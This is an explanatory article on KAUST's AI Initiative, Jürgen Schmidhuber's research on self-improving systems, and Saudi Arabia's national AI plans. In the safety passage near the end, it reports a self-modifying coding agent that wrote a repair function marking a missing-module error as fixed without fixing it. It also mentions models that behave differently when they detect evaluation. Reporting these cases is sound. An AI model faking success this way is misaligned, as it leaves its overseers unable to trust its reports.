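# KAUST's AI Initiative, Jürgen Schmidhuber and Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions

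## KAUST, Jürgen Schmidhuber and the appointment of 2021

King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) is a public research university at Thuwal, on the Red Sea coast of Saudi Arabia. It opened in September 2009, teaches in English and awards only master's and doctoral degrees. In 2021 it hired the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-inventor of one of the most widely used neural networks of the 2010s, to direct its AI Initiative, a university-wide programme of AI research and teaching. Schmidhuber has wanted since his youth to build a machine that improves itself until it is smarter than he is, and he thinks fears that such machines will cause human extinction are misplaced. The Saudi state created KAUST, and it hopes that science, and more recently AI, will help the country depend less on oil.

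### A university with a national task

Saudi governments have promised to diversify the economy since their first five-year plan in 1970. They had made little progress when Abdullah bin Abdulaziz became king in 2005, as Al-Shobakky recounts in *The University the King Built* (2018). Abdullah put about a quarter of the annual budget into education and opened more than a dozen public universities, but the government wanted faster results. With help from foreign advisers and consultants, it settled on a cross between a national laboratory, which does research in areas chosen beforehand, and a research university, which trains doctoral students. Admitting no undergraduates gave the professors more time for research. It also spared the university the pressure to admit well-connected applicants, according to two people who knew the early discussions.

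Under its articles of governance, quoted in Ulaby (2010), *KAUST*, the university was to be "a catalyst for diversification" towards a knowledge-based economy. Fawwaz Ulaby, the founding provost, writes that the campus went up in 20 months at a cost of $10 billion, with about 200 engineers and managers on loan from Aramco, the state oil company. In KAUST's *Message from the King*, the king called the university a new "House of Wisdom", after the centre of learning in medieval Baghdad. Physics Today's *Saudi Arabia sets up research university* (2007) reported that sceptics would rather have spent the money on improving the country's existing schools and universities.

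Abdullah launched KAUST with an endowment of $10 billion, which by Al-Shobakky's account later grew to $20 billion. Arab News, in an interview with a later president, Tony Chan, gives $20 billion as the original sum. By Al-Shobakky's figures for 2017, the endowment came to about $130 million per professor, compared with about $15 million at Harvard. KAUST guaranteed each professor annual research money, from $350,000 for a beginner to more than $1 million for a senior professor, and new arrivals could also get up to $3 million in equipment. Ulaby estimated that professors in the United States spent about a quarter of their time applying for grants, with a success rate of 10 to 20 per cent.

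KAUST could not offer tenure because Saudi law gives foreigners few routes to permanent residence. Professors work on contracts of five to seven years, which most full professors can renew. The terms still attracted a largely foreign faculty. Of the 71 professors who started in 2009, a fifth came from the United States and a tenth from Germany, according to Physics Today's *International research university opens in Saudi Arabia* (2009). KAUST planned to have 250 professors within a decade but had only 154 in September 2017. KAUST (2025) reports 184 professors in November 2025, along with 1,851 students, 35 per cent of whom were Saudi.

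KAUST is free from the ordinary rules for Saudi universities, though it is hardly independent of the government. Ulaby describes a self-perpetuating board of trustees, and the education ministry has no say over KAUST, which could therefore teach men and women together when no other Saudi university did. But the oil minister chaired the first board, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was chairman in 2023, when he launched a strategy that tied KAUST's research to state priorities. KAUST's *Board of Trustees* page now lists the energy minister as chairman and the minister of the National Guard as his deputy.

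In January 2015, after a Saudi court sentenced a blogger to prison and flogging, eighteen Nobel laureates wrote an open letter asking influential people at KAUST to speak up for the freedom to dissent. Jean-Lou Chameau, then KAUST's president, replied that he preferred to keep out of political issues and that the university would contribute through its graduates.

### Schmidhuber's work before 2021

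Schmidhuber was born in Munich in 1963 and earned his degrees at the Technical University of Munich. From 1995 he directed IDSIA, an AI laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, where his students included Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. He was also a professor in Lugano, and in 2014 he co-founded NNAISENSE, a company set up to build neural networks for industry.

Schmidhuber is best known for long short-term memory (LSTM), which he published in 1997 with his student Sepp Hochreiter. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable values, called weights, and training gradually changes them to reduce the network's errors. A *recurrent* network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one item at a time and carries a running state from each step to the next. Training it involves tracing an error at the end of the sequence back to its cause near the beginning, and each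 step back multiplies the correction by some factor. If that factor is 0.9, only about 0.00003 of the correction is left after 100 steps, so the network cannot learn that the first word matters to the hundredth. Hochreiter analysed this "vanishing gradient" in his 1991 diploma thesis.

LSTM gets round the problem with a protected store, the cell. Irie and Gershman (2025), in *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, write its update as

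c(t) = r(t) · c(t−1) + i(t) · z(t)

where c is the content of the cell, z is new material, and r and i are "gates", values that the network computes afresh at each step. The gate i sets how much new material enters, and r sets how much of the old content stays. (A third gate controls how much of the cell the rest of the network can use.) When r is close to 1 the old content passes on almost unchanged, and so does the correction on its way back, over hundreds of steps if need be. In the 1997 design r was always 1. The adjustable version, now standard, followed in 2000.

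Few academic inventions have been as commercially successful as LSTM. Google reported in 2015 that it had helped cut transcription errors in its voicemail service by 49 per cent, according to Al-Monitor's *AI pioneer Schmidhuber bets on Saudi Arabia for trillion-dollar breakthrough* (2024). Apple, Amazon and Facebook used LSTM for speech and translation. The Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that suits parallel hardware much better, replaced it in language processing in the late 2010s.

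Schmidhuber has a claim on the Transformer too, and here one has to be careful about what exactly he did. A Transformer computes three vectors for each word: a key, a value and a query. It compares the current query with all the keys so far, turns the scores into proportions with a function called softmax, and averages the values in those proportions. The list of keys and values keeps growing, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times the computation. In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed a pair of networks in which a slow one continually rewrites the weights of a fast one. For each input the slow network produces two vectors, multiplies every component of one by every component of the other, and adds the resulting table to the fast weights W:

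W(t) = W(t−1) + v(t) ⊗ k(t)

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that a Transformer without its softmax does the same arithmetic as a fast weight programmer. Its output is the sum of all the v ⊗ k tables applied to the query. One table of fixed size can therefore replace the growing list, and computation rises only in proportion to the length of the text. However, if the keys have d components, the table can hold no more than d associations before they start to interfere with one another.

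Schmidhuber is an interested party in that paper, but the algebra takes three lines and anyone can check it. The paper also credits two other groups, in 2016 and 2020, with earlier steps in the derivation. It shows that his 1991 network closely matches the core of the *linear* Transformer, a variant that needs less computation. The 1991 network lacked the softmax and separate query used in the Transformer that Google published in 2017.

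Claims of this kind are behind his long quarrel with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning. Schmidhuber accuses them of republishing ideas from his laboratory and from others without credit. He gives his version of the history in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022), and in 2024 he said that the three should lose their awards. LeCun had told The New York Times in 2016 that Schmidhuber was obsessed with recognition and "keeps claiming credit he doesn't deserve". Schmidhuber answered that LeCun had not offered a single example. A resemblance between two pieces of work can settle who had an idea first, but it cannot show that the later authors knew of the earlier paper. Schmidhuber replies that this makes no difference, because he thinks even someone who reinvents an idea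 innocently has to publish a correction. Hinton and Bengio have since become two of the best-known people to warn that AI could end humanity, and a reader who knows about the quarrel may well take Schmidhuber's dismissal of the danger for part of it.

### Recursive self-improvement

The aim that Schmidhuber puts first, *recursive self-improvement*, is older than any of these inventions. It is a process in which an AI system improves the method by which it improves itself. The test in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) is whether a change that the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. A program that looks for better chess strategies by a fixed search rule fails this test, however good its strategies become. It passes if it rewrites the search rule and then uses the new rule to look for an even better rule.

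Many people now use the term "recursive self-improvement" more loosely than Schmidhuber does. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found it applied to language models that merely revise their own answers, to models that train on text they have generated, and to systems that carry out AI research. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts any process in which AI speeds up AI research and the better AI then speeds it up further. In *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (2020), Schmidhuber describes code that can modify itself in any computable way, inside a framework that lets only useful modifications survive.

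His first attempt was his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987). In it he applied genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by variation and selection, to itself, so that the system would evolve better ways of evolving programs, then better ways of finding those, and so on. His results, he wrote in the abstract, were "not suited to show concrete cases of self-reference", and the computers of the day were far too weak. In slides from January 2017, Schmidhuber (2017) labelled the same thesis "First concrete RSI". The abstract is more accurate, because he had described such a system but had not yet shown one working.

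In 1992 Schmidhuber designed a network that could read and change its own weights, and in 1994 a learning system that modified itself and kept each change only as long as its rewards continued to grow faster. His Gödel machine of 2003 is a design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) calls it the strictest mathematical form of the idea.

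### The appointment

Arab News' *Who's Who* (2021) reported on 7 September 2021 that Schmidhuber would direct the AI Initiative, and KAUST's computing division gave 1 October as his first day. Wolfgang Heidrich had run the Initiative as founding interim director, with Bernard Ghanem as deputy director. The provost, Lawrence Carin, was also a prominent AI researcher and had come from Duke University that January. According to *Leading the Future of AI Research*, an article in the university's magazine that autumn, Saudi Arabia already ranked among the top 20 countries for papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, and all of the Saudi papers came from KAUST.

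KAUST described Schmidhuber's job mostly as building up the Initiative. He was to recruit professors and promising students, develop courses, encourage start-ups and deal with government bodies and companies. According to the computing division, he would also plan the Initiative's research. KAUST expected AI to help with the data from the kingdom's "gigaprojects", its vast state-backed developments, and with hydrogen, carbon capture, solar and wind power. According to the magazine article, KAUST would also work with the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority, the government body for data and AI policy, and the new director's name would add "gravitas". His listed duties did not include work on self-improving machines, but Schmidhuber told Al-Monitor in 2024 that the post was compatible with his plan from the 1970s to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire.

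Schmidhuber explained his move to KAUST in Thuwal in *Jürgen Schmidhuber*, an interview with Tian Siqi (田思奇, 2024) for the Chinese technology outlet Jazzyear. He said that Switzerland was a great place for science but had nothing like KAUST, which he said had overtaken Caltech and Princeton in impact per professor. He also saw KAUST as a chance to push AI research further. He added that Saudi money benefits everyone, because his group publishes much of its work as open source that people in China, the United States and elsewhere can use. He also cited "excellent conditions" to Al-Monitor.

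The ranking he cites is real, at least for citations per faculty member, on which KAUST has had the top score for years. That measure probably makes a university look stronger than it is when it has no undergraduates and, on KAUST's own figures, four or five researchers and postdocs for every professor. But guaranteed money, a large research staff and little teaching are good reasons for someone in his position to move. He also did not have to give up his Swiss post, since Tian still listed him as scientific director of IDSIA in 2024. His title at KAUST has since changed. Business Today Middle East's *Professor Jürgen Schmidhuber, Co-Chair, Center of Excellence for Generative AI, KAUST* (2026) lists him as co-chair of the centre, which the university launched in July 2024 with Ghanem, his former deputy, as chair.

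## Research at KAUST from the AI Initiative to the generative AI centre

### What became of the AI Initiative

Schmidhuber's new title came with a change in how KAUST organises its AI research. In April 2024 the AI Initiative still had its own leadership page, KAUST's *Leadership*, which listed Schmidhuber and his deputy, Ghanem, along with a third professor, Peter Richtárik, and an operations manager. Many more researchers were affiliated with the Initiative. *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind* (Zhuge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) had 26 authors, 16 of whom gave it as an affiliation.

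KAUST announced the Center of Excellence for Generative AI on 1 July 2024, according to Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's KAUST is pushing the envelope on Generative AI possibilities*. The Center's field, models that produce text, images or code, is narrower than the Initiative's. That September KAUST presented it as one of four new centres, alongside those for health, renewable energy and food security. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia's KAUST is building the tools, talent, and vision* (2025) reported that the Center had 30 professors and five research programmes by August 2025. Its projects follow the state's four research priorities (health, sustainability, energy and "economies of the future"), and it also does basic research on AI.

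KAUST's own pages are inconsistent about whether the Center replaced the Initiative. The notice introducing the Center names its chair and co-chair but does not mention the Initiative. In February 2026, one KAUST profile, *Juergen Schmidhuber*, still listed him as the Initiative's director. By May, KAUST's computing division described him as co-chair of the Center and listed the directorship only among his memberships, dated 2021. Schmidhuber gave his affiliation as "KAUST GenAI" in September 2026. The same two professors lead both bodies, and his group credits the Center with funding in recent papers. The Center has most likely taken over the Initiative's work, though KAUST's notices about the Center do not mention a merger or a closure.

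### Societies of language models

*Mindstorms* grew out of an idea that Schmidhuber published in 2015. A neural network learning a new task may do better by querying a second network that has already learned a lot than by learning everything from scratch. In the 2023 version, the networks query one another in plain English.

Zhuge and colleagues used two language models and three image models to answer questions about pictures. The first language model generates a smaller question, the three image models answer it, and the first model uses their answers to generate another. After a fixed number of rounds, the second language model receives a summary and picks the final answer. The system got 67.42 per cent of a multiple-choice test right, against 60.3 per cent for the best single model in the comparison. That gap could come from the discussion, the quality of the models taking part, or both.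 Accuracy also rose with each image model added, from one to three, which is better evidence that the combination helped.

Some of the other results were weaker. Accuracy fell when the image models could vote on the answer, perhaps because those models understood language poorly. In a test with 3D models, discussion beyond two rounds brought no improvement. The largest society, with 129 members, wrote instructions for an image generator, and the team judged the pictures by eye. Eight of the ten authors from outside KAUST worked at IDSIA, Schmidhuber's Swiss laboratory, so it also had a large part in the project.

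Zhuge, Schmidhuber and others followed it in 2024 with GPTSwarm. *AQA* (2024) describes GPTSwarm as a graph in which each node is an operation, such as a query to a language model. GPTSwarm improves the wording of the queries and removes nodes and links that do not help. *Multi-Agent Design* (2025), which proposed its own rival method, found that this pruning saved computation more than it improved answers. The rival method did better by 8 per cent on a mathematics test and 6 per cent on a programming test.

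### The Gödel machine

In these systems people still designed the procedure that makes the improvements. The Gödel machine removes that restriction. As Schmidhuber (2003) sets it out in *Gödel Machines*, it starts with two programs. One acts in the world, and any ordinary learning method will do for it. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own code, the rewards it can earn and whatever its designers know about its surroundings. The machine tries to maximise

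u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

which is the expected sum of its rewards r from the present moment t to the end of its life T. The searcher produces pairs, each made up of a candidate program and an attempted proof. The machine switches to a candidate only when it has proved that switching now gives a higher u than keeping the present code. The new program may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

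If the machine keeps its present code, it can still search further and find something better later. A valid proof therefore also shows that waiting is not worthwhile, so Schmidhuber can call each change globally optimal, given the axioms and proof search the machine started with.

The drawback is that the machine must skip every improvement it cannot prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so some useful changes stay out of reach even with unlimited computing power. A real machine also misses improvements it cannot prove in the time and memory it has, and this second limit matters much more in practice. For example, before rewording an instruction to a language model, a program would have to prove that the new wording is better. It would need to reason about how billions of weights respond to unseen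 problems, and nobody has axioms for that. The Decoder, in *A self-rewriting AI from KAUST revives Jürgen Schmidhuber's vision*, calls such proofs nearly impossible in practice.

### Tests in place of proofs

A more practical method, using coding agents, appeared in 2025. A coding agent is a language model inside an ordinary program that lets it edit files and run commands. Because that program is code, the agent can modify it like any other software, and researchers can then test whether the new version solves more programming problems. Such tests are far easier than proofs, but they don't guarantee how the agent will perform on other problems.

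*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), from the Tokyo company Sakana AI and the University of British Columbia, keeps an archive of all the agents it has produced. It picks a parent at random, with odds that depend on the agent's test score and number of children, and the parent writes a modified version of itself. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), or SICA, always uses the best agent so far as the parent. Half of an agent's rating is its test score, and the other half rewards low cost and speed. The language model stays the same in both systems.

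Both methods assume that an agent which is good at programming problems will also produce good successors. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this is often wrong. All eight authors, Schmidhuber among them, were at KAUST, and the Center paid for the research. They judge an agent by its clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor together with all its descendants. Ideally they would know how good the best agent in that family will be when the search ends. Since they cannot know this in advance, they estimate it from the tests so far:

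estimate for an agent = tests passed by its family / tests taken by its family

Suppose agent A has passed 14 of 20 tests, and its two children have passed 9 and 10 of 20. Agent B has passed only 10 of 20, but its two children have passed 13 each. A has the highest score of the six, 70 per cent, so a rule that always modifies the best agent would choose it again. But A's family has passed 33 of 60 tests, or 55 per cent, while B's has passed 36, or 60 per cent. On this estimate B is the better parent, and its children, at 65 per cent each, look better still. Pooling the results also reduces the effect of luck. An agent that passes 55 per cent of tests in the long run will pass 14 or more out of 20 about one time in eight.

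The Huxley-Gödel Machine draws a random number for each agent from a distribution around its estimate, and modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is narrower the more tests the agent's family has taken, so agents from families with few tests still have a chance of being chosen. As the budget runs out, the draws vary less and the search settles on the families that have done best. The system also limits how fast it creates new agents, to about 55 after 800 tests. At the end it picks a winner by each agent's own results, since descendants no longer matter.

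The name is based on a theorem by Wang and colleagues, who prove that a search with access to the true value of each family could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent's performance counts, that tests are repeatable, that every modification uses the same amount of resources and that proofs use none. These assumptions remove most of what makes a Gödel machine impractical. The working system only estimates each family's value, so the theorem does not guarantee that its changes are improvements.

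### What the experiments found

The KAUST team used two sets of programming problems. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, of which the first experiments used 60, and Polyglot has exercises in several programming languages. The team first tested how well each method's measure predicted the best score among an agent's descendants, with a correlation of 1 meaning perfect prediction and 0 meaning none. When well-tested agents counted for more, the family estimate had a correlation of 0.78 on the software problems and 0.63 on Polyglot. The agents' own scores, on which the two older methods rely, had correlations between 0.27 and 0.44. When all agents counted equally, the family estimate's lead over SICA on the software problems was smaller, at 0.51 to 0.44.

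The team then gave all three methods the same starting agent and 800 tests.

| Method | 60 software problems | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The score differences are small. The scores on the 60 software problems correspond to 34, 32 and 30 solved, and the Polyglot percentages are consistent with 18, 16 and 15 out of 59. Chance could easily account for a lead of two problems. The saving in computing time is more convincing, although part of it comes from better scheduling, which keeps processors from sitting idle. The experiments, including those with the rival methods, cost about $5,000.

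A longer search, with 8,000 tests on all 500 software problems, raised a stronger starting agent from 53.2 to 61.4 per cent. That was the best result on the public leaderboard for any agent using GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an agent chosen for its score on certain problems may only have adapted to those problems, so they also tested it on 207 problems from a related set, SWE-bench Lite, that the search had not used. It solved 83, against 72 for the starting agent, which is the paper's best evidence that the search made the agent better at programming. SWE-agent, a program designed by people, solved 82 with the same language model.

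The paper's title claims "human-level" design of coding agents. To support this, the team put the larger GPT-5 into the winning agent, which then solved 171 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite. The best entry on the leaderboard, SWE-agent with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, had solved 170. On the 207 unused problems, the KAUST agent solved 99 to SWE-agent's 100. The result can fairly be called a tie, but it can't show which program was better designed because the two agents used different language models.

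SWE-bench Verified has since lost its value as a test. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the checks it audited rejected correct solutions. The score of 61.4 per cent therefore means little on its own. Comparisons between agents that use the same model are less affected, because any answers the model remembers are available to both agents. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) raises the wider worry that repeated selection on a fixed test favours changes that help only on that test, and examines whether agents can choose their changes without one.

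None of these scores shows that the agents got better at *improving* agents. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) describes a way to test this, in which an early and a late version each improve the same starting program and the results are compared. Other researchers who have made this comparison report mixed findings. In one system, the improved improver helped with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5. In another, a discovered agent finished at 0.780 and one designed by people at 0.782. The Huxley-Gödel Machine does modify the program that writes the next modification, but its rule for choosing parents and its language model stay fixed, whereas Schmidhuber's 2003 design could rewrite all of its software. Wang and colleagues presented the work at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026.

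### The post at Sakana AI

In September 2026 Schmidhuber joined Sakana AI, the company behind the rival system, as chief scientific advisor. The company announced on 24 September, in *The Next Frontier* (2026), that he would hold the post "alongside his current positions", travel to Tokyo regularly and help guide its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab. He already knew its chief executive, David Ha. In 2018 they wrote a paper together on agents that learn inside a model of their surroundings. Schmidhuber has held several posts at once for years. The KAUST list that still includes the Initiative also includes an advisory post from 2021 at AIRI, an AI institute in Moscow, but does not show whether he still holds it.

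Sakana AI set up the lab earlier in 2026. It wants AI agents to write, test and check the code of the models they run on, and hopes to do this with much less computing power than the largest American and Chinese companies use. This is closer to Schmidhuber's aim than anything in the Center's stated purpose. On 26 October he gave the main lecture at a symposium in Tokyo for more than 400 people, where Sakana AI (2026) announced that it would train its own language models from scratch. It plans to release the first small model in spring 2027.

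In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987*, Schmidhuber (2026) writes that self-improving software has become practical because computing is much cheaper, but that full self-improvement will also need machines that improve their own hardware. Sakana AI's plans for robots and manufacturing fit that view.

### Other groups' models, and work on safety

Other KAUST professors led several of the university's language-model projects. Mohamed Elhoseiny's group released MiniGPT-4 in 2023. It connected an existing image model to an existing language model through a single trained layer and left both models unchanged. MiniGPT-4 could describe photographs in detail and turn a hand-drawn sketch into a working web page, which showed that such abilities required little extra training.

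CAMEL, from Ghanem's group in the same year, gives two copies of a language model different roles, such as a stock trader and a programmer. One instructs the other until they finish a task that a person described in a sentence. The pairs could work through many tasks without further help, but they sometimes swapped roles by mistake, repeated instructions back to each other and got stuck in loops.

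AceGPT, also from 2023, is an Arabic model that KAUST researchers built with the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen. They further trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on Arabic text and on questions from Arabic speakers, then rewarded answers that suited local culture and values. AceGPT beat the other open Arabic models of the time on several tests, so a university could get a competitive Arabic model without training one from scratch. The Center has continued this work on Arabic with tutoring software in Arabic and English. Peter Wonka, one of its founding members, told Arab News that many companies want AI they can run locally because they worry about sending their data to large technology firms.

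There is little sign of research on AI safety at KAUST, and none of the Center's stated priorities is about it. Arab News refers to "KAUST's AI safety research", but in that article Wonka describes an ordinary problem with chatbots, that they can confidently give wrong answers. He doubts that anyone will build a tool that never does this, and would rather teach people to work with tools that sometimes fail. In February 2026 KAUST made reasoning and trust themes of its annual symposium for young researchers, for which it chose 25 people from more than 430 applicants. One of them, Sahar Abdelnabi, who works in Tübingen and not at KAUST, studies how models change their behaviour when they detect that they are being evaluated.

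*Huxley-Gödel Machine* has no safety section in its main text, although its agents rewrite their own code. An appendix prints part of one agent's modification to itself, a function for repairing errors. If a software module is missing, the function only notes that it "would attempt" to install the module, then returns a value that marks the error as fixed. Sakana AI has had the same kind of problem in its own systems, and lists changes that pass the tests but fail in real use among the main difficulties of self-improving AI.

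## KAUST's part in Saudi Arabia's national AI plans

### From Vision 2030 to HUMAIN

KAUST's AI research is meant to serve national plans that go back to April 2016, when Mohammed bin Salman, then deputy crown prince, launched Vision 2030, the government's programme to make the economy less dependent on oil. In August 2019 King Salman created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) to run data and AI policy. SDAIA counts 66 of Vision 2030's 96 objectives as related to data and AI, which probably reflects its own ambitions as much as the programme's content.

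In October 2020 SDAIA published a national AI strategy. By 2030, Saudi Arabia was to rank among the top 15 countries in AI, train 20,000 specialists, have 300 start-ups in the field and attract 75 billion riyals ($20 billion) of investment. It met the first target early, at least in the 2024 index from the British media company Tortoise, which ranked it 14th of 83 countries. That index scores government plans as well as research.

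The published training figure is far above the target. Joudah (2026), in *Saudi Arabia trains over 1m people in push for ethical AI*, put it at more than a million that September. But a programme of that size must consist mainly of short introductory courses, so the total is weak evidence of how many specialists there are. Ordinary use of AI is growing fast. In 2025, 45.2 per cent of Saudi internet users used AI tools, more than double the share a year earlier, according to Arab News' *Saudi AI tool adoption more than doubles to 45.2%* (2026). Among people in their twenties, the share was 55.7 per cent.

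In May 2025 the Saudi state itself became a large investor in AI infrastructure. The crown prince launched HUMAIN, a company that builds data centres, models and applications, the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh. HUMAIN belonged to the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the sovereign wealth fund the crown prince chairs. Nvidia agreed to supply the company with an initial 18,000 chips. That November the Saudi and US governments signed an AI partnership in Washington. The US Commerce Department then allowed HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips, provided it met security and reporting requirements.

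### HUMAIN in autumn 2026

Aramco has since bought 49 per cent of HUMAIN for about $2.6 billion in cash, paid during 2026, and some of its own AI and digital assets. PIF keeps the other 51 per cent, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). HUMAIN plans to have 3 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity by 2030, measured by the electrical power the centres can supply to their computers.

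The individual projects are much smaller. In October, HUMAIN and Nvidia announced plans for up to 84 megawatts (MW), or about 27,000 chips, with the first due before the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). At the same ratio, 3 GW would mean nearly a million chips. An unnamed American customer will use 50 of the 84 MW, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), so much of the new capacity will not serve Saudi researchers or companies.

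HUMAIN also invited bids that month for a 100 MW centre in Riyadh. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimated the construction contract at $1 billion. At that price, building 3 GW would cost about $30 billion excluding chips, more than eleven times what Aramco has paid in.

In November the National Infrastructure Fund, a state lender, agreed to lend HUMAIN up to $667 million in two loans. The larger loan pays for grid connections for up to 1 GW, and the smaller for chips that draw about 25 MW, less than 1 per cent of the 2030 target. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) interprets this as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. But financing the grid first may simply follow the normal order of construction, since a data centre needs its substation before its chips.

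All of these deals came during or after a war that hit data centres elsewhere in the Gulf. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against neighbours that host American forces. In March, Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one in Bahrain, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Amazon's centres in both countries were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). UAE officials now expect to spread a planned 5 GW campus over several sites, and are considering air defences and underground buildings.

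Saudi plans seem to have changed less. Amazon still expected to open its Saudi cloud centres in 2026, according to *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (Combs, 2026), and HUMAIN kept signing contracts. But the danger is similar. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Iran attacked Gulf data centres because the American military was using the same commercial cloud for its operations. If that is right, HUMAIN's dependence on American partners and customers makes its sites more likely targets.

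### What KAUST supplies

KAUST contributes mainly people and research. It has no undergraduates, so it reaches younger Saudis through the KAUST Academy, a training arm that runs AI courses with SDAIA. In 2023 the Academy ran one summer school for high-school pupils and another for the country's best undergraduates, with lessons in AI, applied mathematics and scientific writing. Schmidhuber told Arab News at the launch that some of the Academy's graduates had found jobs at Aramco, SDAIA and the information ministry, and others had won places at leading universities abroad.

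KAUST had only about 650 Saudi students across all subjects in November 2025. Even if all of them worked on AI, they would be a small part of the 20,000 specialists in the national strategy. KAUST probably matters more for the level of training it offers, because a country that wants its own AI researchers, and not only people who can use AI tools, needs somewhere for them to earn a doctorate.

In July 2024 Ghanem told Arab News how the Center of Excellence for Generative AI would serve the state's four research priorities. Under health, the Center planned models that read clinical images and help design drugs for Arab patients. Under sustainability, it would use satellite data for farming and weather forecasts. A chemistry project would connect a model to a robotic laboratory, where robots would try to make the materials the model proposed. Several later agreements are also still plans.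 In October 2025 KAUST signed a memorandum on medical AI with the International Medical Center, a Saudi hospital. According to KAUST, another memorandum, with the consulting firm Deloitte, is meant to bring the university's AI research into Saudi businesses.

KAUST also invests in start-ups and runs an accelerator for them. Some of its better-known companies have little to do with AI. Red Sea Farms, for example, grows vegetables with salt water, and NOMADD makes robots that clean solar panels.

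KAUST's largest piece of AI equipment is the supercomputer Shaheen III, built by the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE). KAUST wanted 20 times the computing power of its previous machine, and the design included about 2,800 Nvidia chips that each combine an ordinary processor with one for AI. In June 2025, the machine's AI section entered the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, in the top 20. Shaheen III is very large for a university machine, but HUMAIN's October agreement with Nvidia alone covers more than nine times as many chips, and they are newer.

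The funding gap between KAUST and HUMAIN is probably even wider. KAUST guarantees the Center's 30 professors a combined $10 million to $30 million or so a year in research money, about 1 per cent of the cash that Aramco put into HUMAIN in 2026. Including salaries, special grants and the supercomputer would raise KAUST's figure but hardly close the gap. Ghanem told Arab News that a shortage of advanced chips would hold back generative AI in the kingdom. The state is addressing that shortage through HUMAIN, and KAUST accounts for a minor part of the spending.

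Policy influence seems to run mostly from the state to KAUST, as in 2023, when the crown prince launched the university's research strategy. SDAIA published the national strategy a year before Schmidhuber joined KAUST. His duties there included dealing with government bodies, which may have given him a chance to advise them, but that doesn't show he helped make policy. In the 2023 interview he spoke of KAUST's research and graduates, and did not claim a role in policymaking.

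### Chinese colleagues and American chips

The chips in Shaheen III were also part of a dispute about KAUST's ties to China. The US had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022, and in August 2023 Nvidia disclosed limits on its sales to some Middle Eastern countries too. In DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023), Christopher Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, said the main fear was Chinese companies using the region to get chips they could not buy directly. KAUST expected 3,000 advanced Nvidia chips by the end of 2023. About 20 per cent of its students, 34 per cent of its postdoctoral researchers and 9 per cent of its faculty were Chinese.

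That October, people at the university told the Financial Times that it could lose the new supercomputer because of its Chinese links. Kerr, Al-Atrush and colleagues (2023) reported in *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* that many of those involved had raised this concern with KAUST's leaders. One cause was AceGPT, the Arabic model that KAUST had built with a university in Shenzhen. Tony Chan, then KAUST's president, had also signed agreements with universities in that city and had just co-written an essay urging America to stop trying to prevent China's rise.

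KAUST replied that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer. It said it followed American export rules, and that only its own system administrator and HPE's staff would have physical and system-level access to Shaheen III. These are sensible precautions against theft of the hardware or misuse of the machine, but they do less to control what researchers learn. When the Trump administration moved to open chip sales to the Gulf, an analyst named Chorzempa told DW that China might gain from sending people to work and learn there, even if it never got the chips. A university with so many Chinese researchers is an obvious place for that to happen, though KAUST also openly publishes much of what they learn.

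Within days of the Financial Times report, the United States extended its licensing rules to Saudi Arabia and many other countries. The AI section of Shaheen III first appeared in the TOP500 about 18 months after KAUST had expected its chips. Licensing may explain part of that delay, but the chips were also in short supply worldwide.

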